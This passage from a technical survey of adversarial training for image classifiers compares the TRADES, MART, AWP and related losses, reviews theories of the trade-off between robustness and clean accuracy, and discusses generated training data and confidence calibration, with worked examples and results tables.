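The two losses push the network's confidence in different directions, an effect that accuracy does not measure. Consider a two-class example in which the margin is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class. A margin of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.73 and a margin of 5 to 0.99. Suppose the attack always halves the margin, so a clean margin of *s* becomes *s*/2. This ratio stays the same if the network's function is made steeper by multiplying all its logits by a constant, because the effect of the attack grows in the same proportion.

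| Clean margin *s* | Clean confidence | Attacked confidence | AT loss | Clean cross-entropy | 6 × KL | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.474 | 0.313 | 0.158 | 0.471 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.252 | 0.079 | 0.469 | 0.548 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.079 | 0.007 | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The AT loss depends only on the attacked margin and falls as that margin grows. The TRADES loss falls until *s* is about 1, rises to a peak near 2.6, then falls again, but it doesn't drop below its value at *s* = 1 until *s* is nearly 4. Because training starts from small margins and moves in small steps, it can settle near *s* = 1, where clean confidence is about 0.73, even though the loss is lower when *s* is above about 4.

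It stops at *s* = 1 because the gradients there nearly cancel. The clean cross-entropy pushes the clean margin up with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. The TRADES penalty pushes the clean margin down with magnitude 0.59 and the attacked margin up with magnitude 0.65. The attacked margin moves only half as far as the clean one, so its gradient counts for about 0.33. The total upward push is therefore about 0.60, against 0.59 downward. A network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident on attacked images or less confident on clean ones.

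This is an illustration and not evidence about trained networks, and its result depends on the assumptions:

- With β below about 3.9, the peak disappears and the TRADES loss falls steadily, as the AT loss does.
- If the attack removed a fixed half logit from the margin instead of half of it, the TRADES losses at the three margins would be 0.471, 0.140 and 0.013, with no reason to stay at low confidence. A network might approach this case by relying on features that the attacker cannot change much within the budget.
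- With the cross-entropy penalty that Zhang and colleagues wrote down, the losses would be 3.96, 2.16 and 0.58. The resting point at low confidence exists only in the KL version.

AT also discourages high confidence when a network cannot defend some of its training images. If an attack turns a clean margin of *s* into −*s*/2, the AT loss is 0.97 at *s* = 1 and 2.58 at *s* = 5, so a steeper function increases the loss. Unlike AT, TRADES also penalizes steepness on images whose label survives the attack. Networks trained with TRADES at β = 6 should therefore be less confident than networks trained with AT, but only measured calibration can confirm this.

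### IKL-AT and other objections to the KL term

Several later methods keep the basic design of TRADES but change the penalty. *PIAT* (2023) argues that requiring outputs of the same absolute size on clean and attacked images is too strict, because attacked images deviate so far from normal data. It also objects that the softmax exaggerates the probability of the correct class and shrinks the others, so a penalty on probabilities neglects the information in the other classes. It proposes comparing the relative sizes of the logits instead.

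The two-class example gives this objection some support. When the clean margin grows from 2.5 to 5, the gap between clean and attacked margins doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 logits, but the KL divergence falls from 0.078 to 0.055 because both confidences are approaching 1. Its gradient with respect to the clean margin falls by about four fifths. Once the clean margin is past the value at which the KL divergence peaks, the KL term therefore does little to close a gap that is large in logits.

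IKL-AT, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the KL divergence with an "improved KL" (IKL) loss. It belongs to the TRADES-style family because it changes how training measures the difference between clean and attacked outputs. Sournac and colleagues group it with TRADES as robust consistency training. They also use the IKL loss as the consistency term of their own method, EV-AT, because they say it gives stable gradients both for the attack and for aligning the two outputs.

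EV-AT applies the IKL loss to the logarithms of the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. These logarithms replace the ordinary logits, and their softmax gives the predicted probabilities. Their overall size also indicates how much evidence the network has for its prediction.

### MART and the images a network already gets wrong

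Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART), proposed by Wang and colleagues, addresses a different weakness, which is that both AT and TRADES treat all training images alike, including those that the network misclassifies without any attack. Strictly speaking, an adversarial example exists only for an image that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

To see whether the distinction matters, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with AT until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They took the 13% it got wrong and an equally large set that it got right, and retrained the network several times, treating one set differently each time:

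- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training lowered robust accuracy drastically. Doing the same to the correctly classified images had only a slight effect.
- Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference. On the correctly classified ones it reduced robustness.
- Adding a KL penalty helped in both cases, but more on the misclassified images.

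The MART loss builds on the last of these results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MART}}=-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The attack maximizes cross-entropy, as in AT, and the first term is the AT loss. The second term penalizes the probability of the most likely wrong class on the attacked image. If the true class has probability 0.5 on that image, this term is 0.51 when the most likely wrong class has 0.4, but only 0.11 when it has 0.1. The third term is the TRADES penalty with a weight that is larger when the true class has a lower probability on the clean image. Here λ multiplies the penalty, as β does, whereas Zhang and colleagues divide by λ. With λ = 5, an image whose true class has a clean probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.25, while one at 0.2 gets a weight of 4.

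MART trains the classifier to predict the true label on attacked images, so it counts as AT-style even though it borrows its penalty from TRADES. In the two-class example with λ = 6, the MART loss falls steadily, as the AT loss does, from 0.991 at a margin of 1 to 0.539 at 2.5 and 0.160 at 5. The penalty shrinks as the clean prediction becomes confident, so it does not produce the peak seen in the TRADES loss.

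In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with MART had 55.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 50.3% for TRADES and 47.6% for AT. Clean accuracies were between 82.9% and 84.4%. They checked for gradient masking with an attack that uses no gradients and found no sign of it.

In the AWP paper, MART on WideResNet-34-10 still had higher accuracy than AT and TRADES under PGD-20, at 58.6%, but lower accuracy than both under AutoAttack, at 51.1%. Most of its lead also disappeared under an attack that maximizes the margin between classes instead of the cross-entropy, where MART reached 54.6% and the other two each reached 54.2%. MART's advantage thus seems largely limited to PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the attack it trains against. But AT also trains against that attack, so the extra terms in the MART loss probably contribute to the advantage.

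### AWP and robust overfitting

AWP keeps the same loss and is designed to narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, which is far larger than the corresponding gap in ordinary training. A PreActResNet-18 trained with AT for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 reached 84% robust accuracy on the training set and 43% on the test set. Its robust accuracy on the test set peaked at epoch 103 and then declined, while its robust accuracy on the training set kept rising. This decline is called robust overfitting.

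The AWP paper links the gap to the sharpness of the loss as a function of the weights. As the gap widened during training, small changes to the weights began to raise the loss more steeply. AWP therefore attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\rho(w+v)$$

Here ρ is the average loss on attacked images, *w* is the weights, *v* is the change to them, and *l* indexes the layers. The limit γ is relative to the size of each layer's weights, and is typically 0.5%. An absolute limit would mean little, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged.

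Each training step first attacks the images with PGD. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, and applies the update to the original weights. A single step of weight perturbation is enough and adds about 8% to the training time. Random changes to the weights do not work nearly as well, because they barely affect the loss until they are so large that the network is hard to train.

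AWP is not part of either family but can extend both, because ρ can be any adversarial loss. The table shows its effect, in per cent, for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.07 | 56.10 | 52.60 |
| AT with AWP | 85.57 | 58.14 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 56.33 | 53.08 |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36 | 59.27 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 51.10 |
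| MART with AWP | 84.43 | 60.68 | 54.23 |

AWP raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 3 points for TRADES and MART and by about 1.4 points for AT. Clean accuracy hardly changes, and for TRADES it rises slightly. Improving robustness usually lowers clean accuracy, so this result fits the idea that AWP reduces overfitting instead of moving along the trade-off that β controls. The robust accuracies are somewhat optimistic for every method, because the paper reports the best test-set result from any checkpoint, chosen separately for each attack.

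*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) concludes that the gain from weight perturbation comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. Robustness to weight changes is not valuable in itself, and too large a perturbation lowers robust accuracy because the network has to use capacity to resist it. The original AWP results largely support this conclusion. On CIFAR-100, AWP raised the last-epoch PGD-20 accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 trained with AT by 9.5 points, from 20.8% to 30.3%. The gain was 3.1 points over the best epoch of AT (27.2%), which early stopping can approximate.

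## Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

Networks trained with the established methods in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues are still about ten percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary network. Some researchers attribute this loss to the task itself, in which case no training method can remove it. Others attribute it to a shortage of training images or a flaw in the training objective, in which case more images or a better objective should reduce it.

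*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. This early evidence seemed to suggest that the trade-off was unavoidable, but comparing existing networks can't show whether another network could do better on both measures, so researchers soon turned to theory.

### A task in which the goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each sample has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one reliable feature and *d* weak ones:

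$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The reliable feature *x*<sub>1</sub> matches the label with probability *p*, say 0.95. Each of the *d* weak features is mostly noise, but its mean is shifted slightly, by η, towards the label. If *d* = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and η = 3/√*d*, about 0.054, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 52% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 3,072 matches it 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifiers therefore rely on the weak features.

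Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 2η, about 0.11. This can move the mean of each weak feature from η*y* to −η*y*, giving the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class. The shift is too small to change the sign of *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is always 1 or −1. The accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, while a classifier that uses only *x*<sub>1</sub> stays at 95%.

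The proof extends this to every classifier, using the fact that some attacked samples are indistinguishable from clean ones. After the attack, a typical sample has an *x*<sub>1</sub> that points to its true label *y* and weak features that point to −*y*. A clean sample of class −*y* with a misleading *x*<sub>1</sub> has exactly the same distribution. A classifier that labels 20% of these attacked samples correctly must therefore mislabel 20% of the matching clean samples.

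Let *e*<sub>1</sub> be the share of all clean samples on which *x*<sub>1</sub> is misleading and the classifier errs, and *e*<sub>2</sub> the share on which *x*<sub>1</sub> is correct but the classifier still errs. Clean accuracy is 1 − *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>, and accuracy under this attack is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e_1+\frac{1-p}{p}\,e_2$$

With *p* = 0.95, this is 19*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>/19. At 99% clean accuracy, the two kinds of error add up to 1%, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. This limit rises to 38% at 98% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%. The classifier based on *x*<sub>1</sub> reaches the 95% limit.

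The theorem assumes an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η and a reliable feature that is sometimes wrong (*p* below 1). It applies to nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones, and even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution, so more training data would not help.

Whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy depends heavily on the size of the attack's budget. In this task the attack changes which label the evidence favours. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is +1 and the weak features are typical of −1, the odds in favour of −1 are more than three million to one. A perturbation of 8/255 may not do this to a photograph of a ship, because a person still sees the same ship. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that a network might rely on such features even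 if a perfect robust classifier exists, and would lose accuracy when adversarial training made those features unusable.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget grew. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained and attacked at the same ℓ∞ budget. The ordinary network had 92.2% clean accuracy.

| Budget | Clean, trained on attacked images | Robust | Clean, trained on half attacked and half clean images | Robust |
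|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6 | 69.9 | 90.1 | 69.1 |
| 4/255 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 88.3 | 55.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 84.7 | 37.6 |

Putting clean images back into training recovers about five points of clean accuracy at the largest budget but lowers robust accuracy by about four points. The loss of clean accuracy is therefore not only a result of leaving clean images out. These networks date from 2018 and are weak by later standards, but varying β in TRADES produces the same pattern.

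### How far apart the classes are

Robustness and accuracy can conflict in this way only if an attacker can move images of one class to where images of another class lie. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is possible in common datasets by finding, for every image, the nearest training image with a different label. They used the ℓ∞ distance (the largest difference in any colour value). If every such distance is more than twice the budget, an attacker can't move two differently labelled images to the same point.

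| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest two images with different labels differ by 54 of the 255 brightness levels in at least one colour value, and the attacker can change each value by at most eight. The SVHN figures exclude two training copies of the same image with conflicting labels and one very noisy training image. Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad classes, also contains a handful of duplicates and noisy images.

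Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Let *r* be half the smallest distance between classes, and let the classifier choose the class with the member nearest to the image. A cat image is at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least 2*r* from every other class. After a perturbation of size ε, it is at most ε from the cats and at least 2*r* − ε from the rest, so the classifier still labels it correctly if ε is below *r*. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. The same classifier can be written as a function whose output changes only gradually around each image, a property called local Lipschitzness.

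This answers Tsipras and colleagues only in part. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the distribution in the earlier theorem is not separated, because normal distributions are unbounded and *x*<sub>1</sub> sometimes disagrees with the label. But a finite dataset drawn from it would easily pass their test. For example, with 50,000 samples, *d* = 3,072 and η = 3/√*d*, the theorem needs a budget of 0.11, so samples with different labels would have to be more than 0.22 apart to pass. Two samples are close in the ℓ∞ norm only if they are close in all 3,072 noisy features, so the nearest pair with different labels will almost certainly be more than 3 apart. A dataset can therefore look widely separated even though no accurate and robust classifier exists for the distribution behind it.

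The gap between the two results arises because the classifier in the separation theorem needs the distance from an image to every possible member of each class, including photographs that nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not distributions. They still expect high accuracy and robustness to be achievable on the test sets, because close pairs of images from different classes must be rare if none appear there. The measurements do rule out a simpler explanation, that CIFAR-10 contains many near-identical images with different labels.

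Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy that remains in practice to poor generalization. On CIFAR-10, their AT network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under a 10-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. An ordinary network's clean accuracy fell much less, from 100% on training images to 93.8% on test images. The AT network thus came close to achieving both clean accuracy and robustness on its training images, which is hard to explain if the two objectives are incompatible.

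If generalization is the problem, a standard remedy for overfitting should improve both clean accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of AT from 91.7% to 93.1% and its PGD accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.6% to 52.3% with almost no change in clean accuracy, but AT gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy. None of the robust networks on CIFAR-10 came within seven points of the ordinary network's clean accuracy.

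### Too few training images

Learning a robust classifier may take more data than learning an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this for two classes whose samples are scattered around opposite centres, θ* and −θ*. The entries of θ* have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each feature has a larger standard deviation, which grows as *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, where *d* is the number of features. One labelled sample is still enough for 99% clean accuracy when used directly as the weights of a linear classifier, because the centre's contributions add up over many features while the noise mostly cancels.

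The noise in the weights no longer cancels under attack. As in the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who shifts every feature by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and here most of that sum comes from noise. Averaging *n* samples divides the noise by √*n*, which reduces how far the attacker can lower the score. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of samples proportional to ε²√*d* is enough, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. For a fixed ε, the extra data needed therefore grows as √*d*, which is about 55 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

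The result depends on the data. In a second model, where every feature is either +1 or −1, rounding each attacked feature to the nearer value undoes a small perturbation, so one sample is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images but reached only 47% robust accuracy on the test set.

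This explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. With enough samples, a classifier in the first model is both accurate and robust, and even a single sample gives good clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains the fall by showing that adding correctly labelled perturbed samples to a small training set can make predictions on clean inputs worse.

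Their simplest example predicts a number from three features with a weighted sum. Suppose the true weights of the first two features are 1 and 0. The only training sample is (0, 0, 1), which reveals the third weight and nothing about the others. When many solutions fit, the method chooses the one with the smallest weights, here 0 and 0 for the first two. If the second feature varies ten times as much as the first in the population, the error is

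$$1\cdot(1-0)^2+10\cdot(0-0)^2=1$$

Now add the perturbed sample (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. The error rises to

$$1\cdot(1-0.5)^2+10\cdot(0-0.5)^2=2.75$$

The new sample was accurate, but it determined only the sum of the two weights. The method split the sum evenly, which introduced an error in the weight of the feature that matters more. Another sample that separated the two weights would bring the error to zero. In general, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the extra samples do no harm once the training data determine every weight.

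Large networks resemble this example because many different weight settings fit the same training images. Adversarial training adds constraints close to each training image, and satisfying them may change the predictions elsewhere. Any resulting loss of clean accuracy isn't inherent in the data or the budget, so it should vanish with enough training images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10.

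### A robust error that penalizes the true probabilities

The objective itself may also be at fault. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the robust error of Mądry and colleagues, written here with the true class probabilities *p*<sub>d</sub> in place of a single label:

$$R_{\text{Madry}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

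*B*(*x*) is the set of permitted images around *x*. The formula compares the network's output at the attacked image *x*′ with the true probabilities at the clean image *x*. If the true probabilities differ at all between *x* and *x*′, a network that outputs them correctly everywhere still has a positive robust error.

Consider two images that lie within the budget of each other. The first shows a ship with probability 0.9 and the second, which is more ambiguous, with probability 0.6. A network that outputs exactly 0.9 and 0.6 has an average robust error of 0.27. A network that outputs 0.75 for both has an error of 0.06, so training favours the wrong answer. Pang and colleagues call this an overcorrection towards smoothness. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares both sets of probabilities at the same image:

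$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

The true probabilities now have an error of zero, and with unlimited data they are the best possible solution.

Pang and colleagues regard the mismatch as an essential reason for the loss of clean accuracy. The example suggests a more limited role, because both networks label both images as ships. More generally, with two classes, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the usual robust error would distort confidence without changing labels, as long as the more likely class never changes within the budget, which Pang and colleagues assume. This is because any output on the wrong side of 0.5 could be moved to the correct side, closer to the true probability of every image in the neighbourhood. The usual robust error can therefore reduce clean accuracy only when the data or the network is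 limited, or when the more likely class changes within the budget.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) considers overlapping classes, where even the best possible classifier makes some errors (the Bayes error). It separates two requirements that robustness papers often conflate. The first is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly and gives every image around it the same label. The second is that the classifier gives every image in the neighbourhood its own correct label, which is harder when the labels are uncertain. Consistency alone is not enough, since a classifier that always answers "ship" is perfectly consistent but has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

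Nobody can compute SCORE for photographs, because doing so requires knowing how the true probabilities change from one image to the next. Pang and colleagues prove that, for a proper distance measure, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant, which reflects how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. The KL divergence is not a proper distance, so they replace it with the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities, which is the square of a proper distance. They also use this bound to explain robust overfitting. Once the usual error falls below the constant, it can fall further only if the network's probabilities become smoother than the true ones, and SCORE then starts to rise.

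On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and no extra data, the replacement raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.5% to 83.8% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%. For AT, clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2. The networks with the new loss were also trained with a different learning rate and a cap on the loss, though TRADES gained nearly as much without the cap. The gain is small compared with the ten-point gap.

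### What more data should do

The four explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for an unlimited supply of training images.

| Explanation | Source of the loss in clean accuracy | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The most accurate predictions depend on features that an attacker can reverse | The loss remains |
| Yang and colleagues | Current training methods generalize poorly | The loss can vanish, if training finds the right classifier |
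| Raghunathan and colleagues | The training images leave too much about the network undetermined | The loss vanishes |
| Pang and colleagues | The usual robust error favours outputs that are smoother than the truth | The loss vanishes with SCORE, but the usual error still gives wrong probabilities |

The first experiments seem to contradict each other. Tsipras and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training sometimes improves clean accuracy when images are scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduces it as more images are added. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the reduction in clean accuracy shrinks as the training set grows.

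Both views could be right, but for attackers of different strengths. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a concurrent analysis of simple models by Min and colleagues. In that analysis, the loss of clean accuracy against a weak attacker first increases with the number of samples and then decreases to zero. Against an attacker strong enough to change the true answer, the loss persists even with infinite data. The dispute then depends on whether 8/255 is a weak or a strong budget for photographs, which experiments on 50,000 images can't settle.

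### Extra and generated images

Robust self-training (RST) adds unlabelled images to the training data. An ordinary network trained on the labelled images labels the new ones, and a robust network is then trained on both sets. In the linear setting, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that RST never has a higher clean error than the ordinary method and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes noiseless targets and unlimited unlabelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested RST on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional images, using a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255.

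| Training | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| AT | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | none | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| AT with RST | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES with RST | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra images substantially raise both clean and robust accuracy. They also help the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is with its clean accuracy of 96.4%. Measured against that, the clean accuracy lost falls from 7.9 points to 4.6 for AT and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Adding ten times as many images as CIFAR-10's training set contains thus removes about two fifths of the loss. The figures for plain AT are identical to those of Mądry and colleagues, whose training recipe may have differed in other ways, so the improvement for AT is less certain than it looks.

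Real images that resemble the training set are hard to collect, so later work generated images instead. Pang and colleagues compiled results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. Three entries from 2020 and 2021 are old by now, but they all use the same very large network, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10, which allows a comparison across amounts of data.

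| Generated images | Passes through the data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| 1 million | 800 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 88.7 | 66.1 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise in the table, whereas changing β alone would raise one and lower the other. The networks trained without generated data were therefore not at a fixed limit. But the returns diminish quickly. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.8 points when the number of generated images went from one million to 100 million, even though training was also much longer. It is still more than six points below the roughly 95% that an ordinary network reaches.

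Generated data also favor a smaller β. When Pang and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 3, using one million generated images and the squared-error version of TRADES, the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 rose from 86.6% to 88.6% and its AutoAttack accuracy stayed at about 61%. In the original sweep by Zhang and colleagues, lowering β from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy by a similar amount but reduced robust accuracy by a percentage point.

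The results on CIFAR-100 are harder to explain by a shortage of data alone, because changing the training objective affected clean accuracy far more than adding images did. One million generated images raised the AutoAttack accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 from 30.0% to 33.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.9% to 60.5%. Switching the objective to squared error with β = 3 then raised clean accuracy to 65.6% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

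The quality of the images matters as well as their number. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compared ways of drawing images from a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step. A better sampling method gave images statistically closer to the real ones, and both clean and robust accuracy rose on CIFAR-10. One of the better settings reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 61% to 62% robust accuracy.

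*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the diffusion model behind these images was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved covers every learning algorithm that starts from a given set of samples, including one that first trains an image generator on them, so generated images can't get around it. If these images help, the original 50,000 must have contained information that adversarial training alone did not use, which supports Yang and colleagues' emphasis on generalization.

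The choice of generated images can introduce bias. The 2023 study built its set of one million by keeping the 20% of five million candidates that an existing network classified most confidently. *Raising the Bar* drew its million at random to avoid this bias. Images that a network classifies confidently are probably easier than typical test images, so training on them might give a robust network fewer uncertain cases than it will later have to classify.

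Even unlimited data would not lead to perfect robust accuracy if some attacked images no longer match their labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore combines scaling laws, which describe how robustness changes with the resources used for training, with a human evaluation. If a person can't recognize an attacked frog, that is evidence that the budget is too large for that image, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. If people recognize the frog but the network doesn't, the error is due to the network.

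### Changing the penalty and mixing two networks

If part of the loss comes from the training method, a better method should recover it without any new images. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) starts from a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,L(x',y)+\beta\,L(x,y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}(z,z')$$

The first two terms train the network to predict the correct label for the attacked and the clean image. The last penalizes the distance between *z* and *z*′, the network's internal representations of the two images. The paper identifies two problems with this loss. Making the representations more alike can conflict with classifying the images correctly, and batch normalization mixes the statistics of clean and attacked images, which differ.

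To address the first problem, the method uses a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two representations as a fixed target so that the penalty moves only the other. It also adds a small network that makes the comparison asymmetric. The stop-gradient could help because, in the two-class example for TRADES, the penalty pulled the clean margin down. Applying it to the clean output would remove this pull while keeping the pressure on the attacked output. To address the second problem, the method keeps separate normalization statistics for clean and attacked images.

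*MixedNUTS* (2024) instead combines the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one, leaving both networks unchanged. Whether such a mixture can keep the strengths of both depends on how confident the robust network is when it is right and when it is wrong.

Suppose the mixture averages the two networks' probabilities in a two-class problem, with weight α on the robust network. Under attack, the ordinary network gives the true class a probability of 0 and the robust one gives it 0.9. The mixture is right if 0.9α exceeds 0.5, so α must be above 0.56. On a clean image that the robust network gets wrong, it might give the true class 0.4 while the ordinary network gives it 0.99. The mixture is then right if α is below 0.83, so any weight between 0.56 and 0.83 classifies both images correctly. But if the robust network were as confident in its mistake as in its correct answer, it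 would give the true class only 0.1. Then α would have to be below 0.55, and no weight would classify both images correctly.

*MixedNUTS* therefore transforms the robust network's logits to widen the difference in confidence between its correct and incorrect predictions. The transformation requires no further training, only a search over a few settings, and it barely changes the robust network's own accuracy. On one benchmark, the mixture had 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy, compared with 95.2% and 68.1% for an earlier mixture that uses an additional network to set the weights. On a harder benchmark, it had 83.1% and 41.8%, compared with 85.2% and 38.7%, so choosing it there again means giving up some clean accuracy for robustness.

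These results are a poor test of the theories, because the ordinary networks had been pre-trained on large datasets and may have had information that the robust networks lacked. They do show that a system can recover clean accuracy without retraining its robust part, if the robust network is less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers.

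## What adversarial training does to confidence calibration

Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones, both in their mistakes and in their correct answers. Several papers describe this as better calibration, but many robust networks are less confident on clean images than their accuracy justifies, and the same network can still be too confident under attack.

### The binning formula

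For *N* predictions sorted into *K* bins by confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

Here |*B*<sub>k</sub>| is the number of predictions in bin *k*, acc(*B*<sub>k</sub>) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(*B*<sub>k</sub>) is their average confidence. Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into three bins:

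| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.047. Confidence is too low in the first two bins and too high in the third, but the errors don't cancel because the formula ignores the direction of each gap. They partly cancel in the overall averages, where confidence is 0.825 and accuracy is 0.862, a difference of 0.037. The ECE is never smaller than this difference, so a reader can use these averages to check a reported ECE without seeing the bins.

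### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Since the ECE has no direction, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, also define two quantities that do. Overconfidence, *o*, is the average confidence on wrong predictions. Underconfidence, *u*, is the average of one minus the confidence on correct predictions. Together they determine the overall difference between confidence and accuracy:

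$$\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}=o\cdot P(\text{wrong})-u\cdot P(\text{correct})$$

An example network has 85% accuracy, and its average confidence is 0.96 when it is right and 0.76 when it is wrong. The table shows the effect of subtracting the same amount from every confidence.

| Amount subtracted | *o* | *u* | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.04 | +0.08 |
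| 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.34 | −0.22 |

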